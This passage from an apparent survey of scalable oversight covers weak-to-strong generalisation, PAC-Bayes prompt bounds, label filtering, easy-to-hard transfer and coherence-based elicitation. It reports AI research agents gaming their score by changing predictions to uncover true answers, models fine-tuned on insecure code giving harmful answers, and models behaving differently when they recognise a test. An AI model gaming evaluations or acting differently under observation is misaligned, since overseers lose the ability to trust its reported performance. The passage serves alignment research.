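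A prior can also provide a guarantee about new cases. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, used a type of result called a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits how much worse a prompt can do on new cases than on the examples used to choose it. For a single prompt $p$, a standard version is

$$R(p) \le \hat R(p) + \sqrt{\frac{-\log P(p) + \log (m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

$R(p)$ is the prompt's error rate on the whole pool of cases, and $\hat R(p)$ is its error rate on $m$ random examples. $P(p)$ is its prior probability, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The true error rate is probably no higher than the measured one plus an allowance. The allowance shrinks as the number of examples increases and grows as the prompt becomes less probable under the prior. Improbable prompts need a larger allowance because a search through a huge number of them is likely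 to find some that do well on the examples by luck.

Madras and colleagues used a language model to define the prior. $P(p)$ is the probability that the model generates the prompt when given a short introduction to the task. $-\log P(p)$ was 17.4 for "Is this hate speech?" and 83.3 for a much longer question that listed race, religion and other characteristics. With 250 examples and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula gives an allowance of 22 percentage points for the short question and 43 for the long one. With 10,000 examples, the allowance for the long question would fall to 7 points, so a good prior matters most when data is scarce.

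They tested the idea on online comments that people had labelled as hate speech or not, with a related formula that gives tighter limits when the measured error is low. The table shows the limits recalculated as if every prompt had been tested on the same number of examples.

| Prompt | Introduction given to the language model | Limit on error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this hate speech?" | Short description of the task | 46.8% | 11.2% |
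| "Does this statement contain hate speech? (Yes/No)" | Text fitted to earlier successful prompts | 58.7% | 10.4% |
| "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" | None | 73.4% | 14.9% |
| Long question chosen for accuracy alone | Short description of the task | 95.3% | 14.1% |

Madras and colleagues got these results from only 150 to 300 examples, while earlier work with tighter limits on the error rate used thousands. But a guarantee that the error rate is below 46.8% is only slightly better than the 50% expected from a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. The differences in test error could also be due to chance.

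This prior measures how natural a prompt sounds rather than how plausible its content is, so "Huskies are the dogs standing on snow" can score well. The bound also measures errors against human labels, so a prompt that reproduced the overseer's mistakes could have an excellent guarantee. That guarantee applies only to cases from the same pool, and it would not cover huskies on grass if every husky in the pool was on snow.

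## Experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker overseer

Learning the prior responds to the worry that a neural network's inductive bias will favour the wrong rule. An alternative hope is that pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, has already biased it towards correct answers. A model that can write complicated code probably also represents internally whether the code does what the user asked. If so, overseers don't have to teach the model what correct code is. They only have to use labels to indicate which of its existing concepts they mean, and imperfect labels might be enough.

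Whether a strong model does better than its overseer depends largely on the kind of mistakes in the labels. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 proofs and gets 200 wrong. If the mistakes are random, "approve correct proofs" matches 800 of the labels and no other simple rule is likely to match more, so a model that learned it would do better than its overseer. But if all 200 mistakes come from approving every long proof, even those with errors, "approve correct proofs and all long ones" matches every label, and a model that learned that rule would repeat the overseer's mistakes.

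Researchers study how a strong model learns from a weaker overseer by letting a weak AI model stand in for the overseer. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods. With the best method, a model learned almost as much from a weaker model's labels as from the true answers. But when the team tried another of the agents' methods on a commercial model, they could not detect a gain.

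### A small model supervises a large one

This line of research began at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small language model on true answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels alone. To find out how well the large model could do, they trained another copy on the true answers. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the student outperforms the small model that supervised it.

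Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student gets. If $A_w$ is the supervisor's accuracy, $A_s$ the student's, and $A_c$ the accuracy of the copy trained on true answers, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_s - A_w}{A_c - A_w}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as true ones. The correct judgment in these experiments is the answer recorded in the dataset.

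On 22 language tasks, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, the student could recover more than 40% of the gap when the two models were close in size, but almost none with the smallest supervisors. Results were worst on reward modelling, where the student had to predict which of several chatbot answers people preferred. It usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task is the closest to what overseers do in RLHF, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably scale poorly to models more capable than people without improvements. They could not explain why reward modelling was so much harder than the language tasks.

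On the language tasks, results improved when the training objective included an extra term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In effect, it gives the student's prior more weight against the labels. It did not always help, and it could make results worse when the student was only slightly more capable than its supervisor.

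A high PGR can also overstate how much the labels contributed. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about science and social situations.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervisor with 1 billion parameters | 43.1% |
| Student with 13 billion parameters, before training | 73.8% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 74.7% |
| Student trained on true answers | 81.2% |

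The PGR is $(74.7 - 43.1)/(81.2 - 43.1)$, or 0.83, mostly because the student already scored 73.8% before training on any labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from that starting point, and by their measure the weak labels produced only $(74.7 - 73.8)/(81.2 - 73.8)$, or 12%, of the possible improvement. The result is consistent with the hope that pretrained models can already answer many of the questions, but training on the weak labels elicited few of the remaining correct answers.

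### Errors the student can learn to copy

More labels from a weak supervisor are not always better. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether a student can outperform a teacher that has the same capacity and learns by the same rule. In a simple linear model it can, but the number of labels should be neither too small nor too large. In earlier experiments with language models, extra labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was far more capable than its teacher.

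One possible reason is that, under Bayes' rule, enough consistent mistakes in the data will outweigh even a strong prior for "correct", as in the example of the advice to encourage delusions. Real networks do not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but Burns and colleagues saw a similar pattern. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 in reward modelling, but the team could identify the peak only by using the true answers.

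Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, perhaps because one model's mistakes are hard for another to learn. The OpenAI team warned that human mistakes may be much easier to learn, since models pretrain on human writing. A future model might therefore learn to answer as a person would, becoming a "human simulator", more readily than GPT-4 learned to imitate GPT-2. If so, these experiments make the problem look easier than it is.

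Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, in a simplified mathematical model, pretraining can give a student a prior, or starting point, from which it learns to outperform its supervisor. The student improves at first, then reaches a limit that depends on the supervisor's bias.

### Deciding which labels to trust

To reduce the number of errors the student copies, Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network to estimate, from the supervisor's internal activity, how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be correct. They then train the student only on the labels with the highest scores. Armstrong's familiarity score had a similar purpose, but this score is learned from data. The student with 13 billion parameters reached 80.9% when trained on filtered labels, almost as high as when trained on true answers. Across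 eight pairs of supervisor and student, students trained on filtered labels did significantly better than those trained on true answers in one pair and significantly worse in two, with no clear difference in the other five.

The small network must itself be trained on some true answers. In this test, it learned from a large set of exam-style questions and then scored labels for other multiple-choice questions. It was less reliable when the type of task also changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. Short contracts with known flaws might be similar enough to train it for the contract of several thousand pages. It is much harder to think of a labelled dataset that would prepare it for the flood plan.

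The AI agents in the study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried many ideas of this kind. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on separate maths and programming datasets. Another method worked on maths but failed on programming, where the student's judgments before training were much worse.

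One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, uses the strong model's own opinion as a prior and estimates how often the weak model errs on different kinds of example. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better than answer B, but the weak model's label favours B. If the weak model is right 60% of the time on such examples, the posterior probability that A is better is

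$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 61\%$$

If the weak model is right 90% of the time, the posterior falls to about 21%.

The team tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. The strong model's opinions on the new data, which served as the prior, were too close to 50% to correct many of the weak labels. The researchers suspect they elicited those opinions badly, since they only let the model choose A or B without any reasoning.

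The agents also found ways to raise their score without learning anything from the supervisor. They noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was often correct, and they tested programs by running them. Because they could submit predictions as often as they liked, they could also find a true answer by changing one prediction and checking whether PGR went up. The researchers had not predicted any of these exploits, and new ones appeared after they patched the old ones.

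### From easy cases to hard ones

Developers could use reliable labels on easy cases, rather than unreliable labels on hard ones, and hope for easy-to-hard generalisation. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to detect malicious computer commands. The probe ranked a safe set of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model and 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model. Chance would be 50%.

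*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports a more conventional test, in which models trained on problems small enough to draw as graphs with at most 14 nodes and edges in total. Every training method except ordinary fine-tuning improved performance on larger problems.

Earlier studies disagree about how far such gains extend. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on easy data often did as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. It measured difficulty in seven ways, six of which reflected what people find hard, such as a question's school grade level. Easy data can be the better choice, because labels for hard questions cost more and contain more mistakes.

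Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, were much less optimistic. They rated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \sigma(\theta_j - \beta_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns reward scores into probabilities. They divided each of six datasets into ten levels, trained a model on one level at a time, and tested it on the other nine. Training helped mostly on neighbouring levels, the gains shrank as the gap between levels grew, and some models did worse than before training.

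The training method may explain some of the disagreement, since Kordi and colleagues used only ordinary fine-tuning. The studies also define "easy" differently. People and models often find different questions hard, so a test set that people consider hard may contain many questions that are easy for models. Kordi and colleagues think this inflated earlier results. For overseers, however, human difficulty matters more, because people can reliably label cases they find easy to judge, even when those cases are hard for models. The study with the more encouraging results is therefore more relevant, although its hard questions still had known answers.

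### Labels chosen for their consistency

Other methods leave out the overseer's labels altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a dataset in whatever way made the labels fit together best. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, gives a set of labels $D$ the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

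The sum measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both marked true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with a few random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and mostly keeps the changes that raise the score.

The paper illustrates this with claims such as "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". Suppose that when the model assumes either claim is true, it gives the other a 95% chance of being true, and when it assumes either is false, it gives the other a 70% chance of being false.

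| Honesty claim | Code claim | Sum of log probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | −0.10 |
| False | False | −0.71 |
| True | False | −4.20 |

None of these rows contains a logical contradiction, so logic alone gives no reason to choose the top row over its exact opposite. Similarly, the reviewer's decisions were equally consistent with the reviewer's values and with their reverse. The top row is chosen only because of what the model has already learned about harmlessness.

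The table below compares models trained on these labels with models trained on labels from outside.

| Task | Labels chosen for consistency | Labels from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Checking school maths | 77.0% | 78.1% (true answers) |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (true answers) |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 79.7% | 80.5% (true answers) |

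People were right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts, so the method brought out an ability that human labels could not have taught. The team also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4, which on average scored as well as one trained with the company's human labels. The new assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and programming.

To show where the method fails, the researchers invented an overseer who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The method did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Consistency can only bring out concepts already prominent in the model, and these may not include an overseer's values.

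*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains these results by arguing that methods such as debate and internal coherence maximisation use the pretrained model as a prior, under which more coherent answers have shorter descriptions. The methods succeed when this prior approximates the process that generates the data well. Methods that rely on consistency therefore still need the good prior that the commenter on Armstrong's proposal asked for.

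A false system of beliefs can be consistent too. For a model trained only on the physics of 1880, claims about the aether would predict one another well. "What most people believe" may also be a more prominent concept than "what is true". Canavan and colleagues tested consistency-based and easy-to-hard methods on data with such competing concepts. Nearly all the methods sorted political statements by political leaning, although the prompt was about whether they were factually correct. When the prompt for a maths problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.

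The tests also mixed maths problems with political claims about what ought to be done, such as typically liberal or conservative opinions. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics, but these methods were about equally confident about both. A system trained this way might be as confident about how many people should exist as it is about maths. Combining several methods helped only partly. The tests did not include fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, which might do better.

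### Predicting how a model will generalise

Researchers have also begun to train models to predict their own generalisation. Before fine-tuning a model on a set of labels, a developer could then ask it how it would afterwards answer questions that the labels don't cover. An easy way to guess is to put some of the labelled examples in a prompt and see how the model responds. But a model can generalise differently from examples in a prompt than from fine-tuning on the same examples. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, while the same kind of examples in a prompt may not.

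In a preliminary 2026 study, researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on slightly harmful advice about one subject, such as careers, and recorded how each copy answered questions about another, such as investing. They then trained the original model to give the same answers as a copy after seeing only a few of that copy's training examples in its prompt. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this method predicted how harmful the answers would be on new subjects better than any of the simpler methods the researchers compared it with. The method failed with a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

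It is not very surprising that a model trained on harmful advice gives more harmful advice, so the team looked for generalisation that people could not foresee. They could not reproduce any clear case in models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one partly predictable case, they fine-tuned a model to call cities now in Poland or Russia by the German names they had before the First World War. When asked which country suffers most from aggression and which is too aggressive, the fine-tuned model answered Poland and Germany, while a predictor trained on unrelated subjects answered Belgium and Montenegro.

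Developers can test these predictions even on questions that nobody can settle. They can fine-tune a model and see what it answers about the flood plan, although they cannot check whether the answer is right. They could use an accurate predictor to foresee a change in the model's answers, but someone would still have to judge whether the change was an improvement.

### Known answers and leaked ones

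The accuracy figures in these experiments depend on answers that the researchers have and the student does not see. These answers let researchers measure success and compare methods quickly, but only on questions that people can settle. Nobody can calculate a PGR for the sixty-year flood plan, for example. The slow-judgments study had the same limitation, since it could test predictions about minutes of thought but not about days.

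True answers also influence which methods researchers keep. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the true answers many times, although they set aside GPT-4 and about half the language tasks until the end. The agents that reached a PGR of 0.97 got a new score after every submission. On questions without known answers, developers would have no such scores and would have to trust that a method chosen on other questions still worked.

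Pretraining may also have exposed the student to the answers. The OpenAI team thought it highly likely that simple science questions like those in their tests appeared in GPT-4's training text in some form. If so, weak labels might only be bringing out what people had already written down, and knowledge that no person has could be harder to elicit. To partly address this, the team used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to label pictures for a stronger vision model that had been pretrained on unlabelled images. The stronger model still did much better than AlexNet.

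Wen, Ankner and colleagues gave several replies to the objection that their models were repeating memorised answers. Before training, their Llama models did little better than chance on the main tasks, which would be surprising if they had memorised the answers. The researchers had also changed the format of the questions, and the data for the Claude assistant was not in its pretraining text. These replies make memorisation less likely, but the models still learned their concepts of truth and helpfulness from human writing, so they may share mistakes that are common in it.

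A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it than in real use, which would weaken any inference from tested cases to untested ones. Canavan and colleagues are particularly concerned about failures that nobody notices. If developers used one of these methods to detect an AI system breaking the law in ways people could not see, they would have no true answers to compare with the method's verdicts, and might learn only after a catastrophe that the method did not work.
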